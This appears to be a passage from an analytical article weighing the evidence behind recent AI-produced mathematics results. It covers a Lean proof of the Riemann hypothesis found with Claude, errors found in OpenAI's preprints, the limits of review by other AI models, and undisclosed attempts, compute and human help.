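In November, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians verified its steps with several proof checkers. The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeta function's nontrivial zeros all have real part 1/2, so Alpöge's proof implies OpenAI's October claim that none has a real part above 7/8. It does not imply OpenAI's claim for the related functions.

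#### Manuscripts without Lean proofs

OpenAI warned that some unformalised results could contain errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for reviewing mathematics, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems, including mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions survived revision.

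The work that found mistakes in all 11 papers promotes OSVerify, and the 11 were not a random sample of OpenAI's papers. The same finding in a random sample would suggest that at least three quarters of the papers contain a mistake. This finding is weaker evidence, but it fits the quick corrections in the October repository. Many of OpenAI's papers probably have repairable errors, and some may have fatal ones.

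Approval by other AI models is weak evidence that a proof is sound. In another case, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no errors in an early draft of a proof over 12 rounds of checks. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places.

Humans had reviewed little of the release. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to publish the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the group had confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The group called the release the start of a process, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths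 Problems* (2026).

### Attempts, compute and human help

A proof's validity doesn't depend on how many times the model failed before finding it. Selective reporting is therefore less harmful here than on Chatbot Arena, where choosing the best of many scores inflates the result. But the failures still matter for judging the model, and for judging proofs approved only by a reviewer who could have missed an error.

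Suppose, for illustration, that a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and reviewers mistakenly accept 2% of its 3,700 wrong proofs. They would publish 374 proofs, of which 74, or 20%, are wrong. If the model had attempted only 1,000 problems and still solved 300, the same reviewers would publish 14 wrong proofs out of 314, or 4%.

OpenAI said the August results cost less than $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In October, OpenAI disclosed that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of them. The model's success rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out correct results that it considered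 minor.

The compute figures are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed attempts took as long, the total would be about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published family. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI reported about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems it tried at the time. It gave no dollar cost, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an outside guess of around $1 million.

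Human help is the hardest to judge from a finished proof. OpenAI's staff steered the Navier–Stokes work a good deal:

- They started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems.
- They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents.
- They moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them a solution to a related one.
- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

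OpenAI openly described most of how it produced the results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all the results in the October papers came from a single agent given a single prompt. The zeta function result was an exception to the standard procedure, and people edited the paper for readability.

OpenAI did not release the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them contained a useful hint. Its advisory group had urged AI companies to release prompts. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that until people can replicate the results with the model, they should treat claims about "one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified". A later test would need new problems, because any model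 trained after October may have learned the published proofs.
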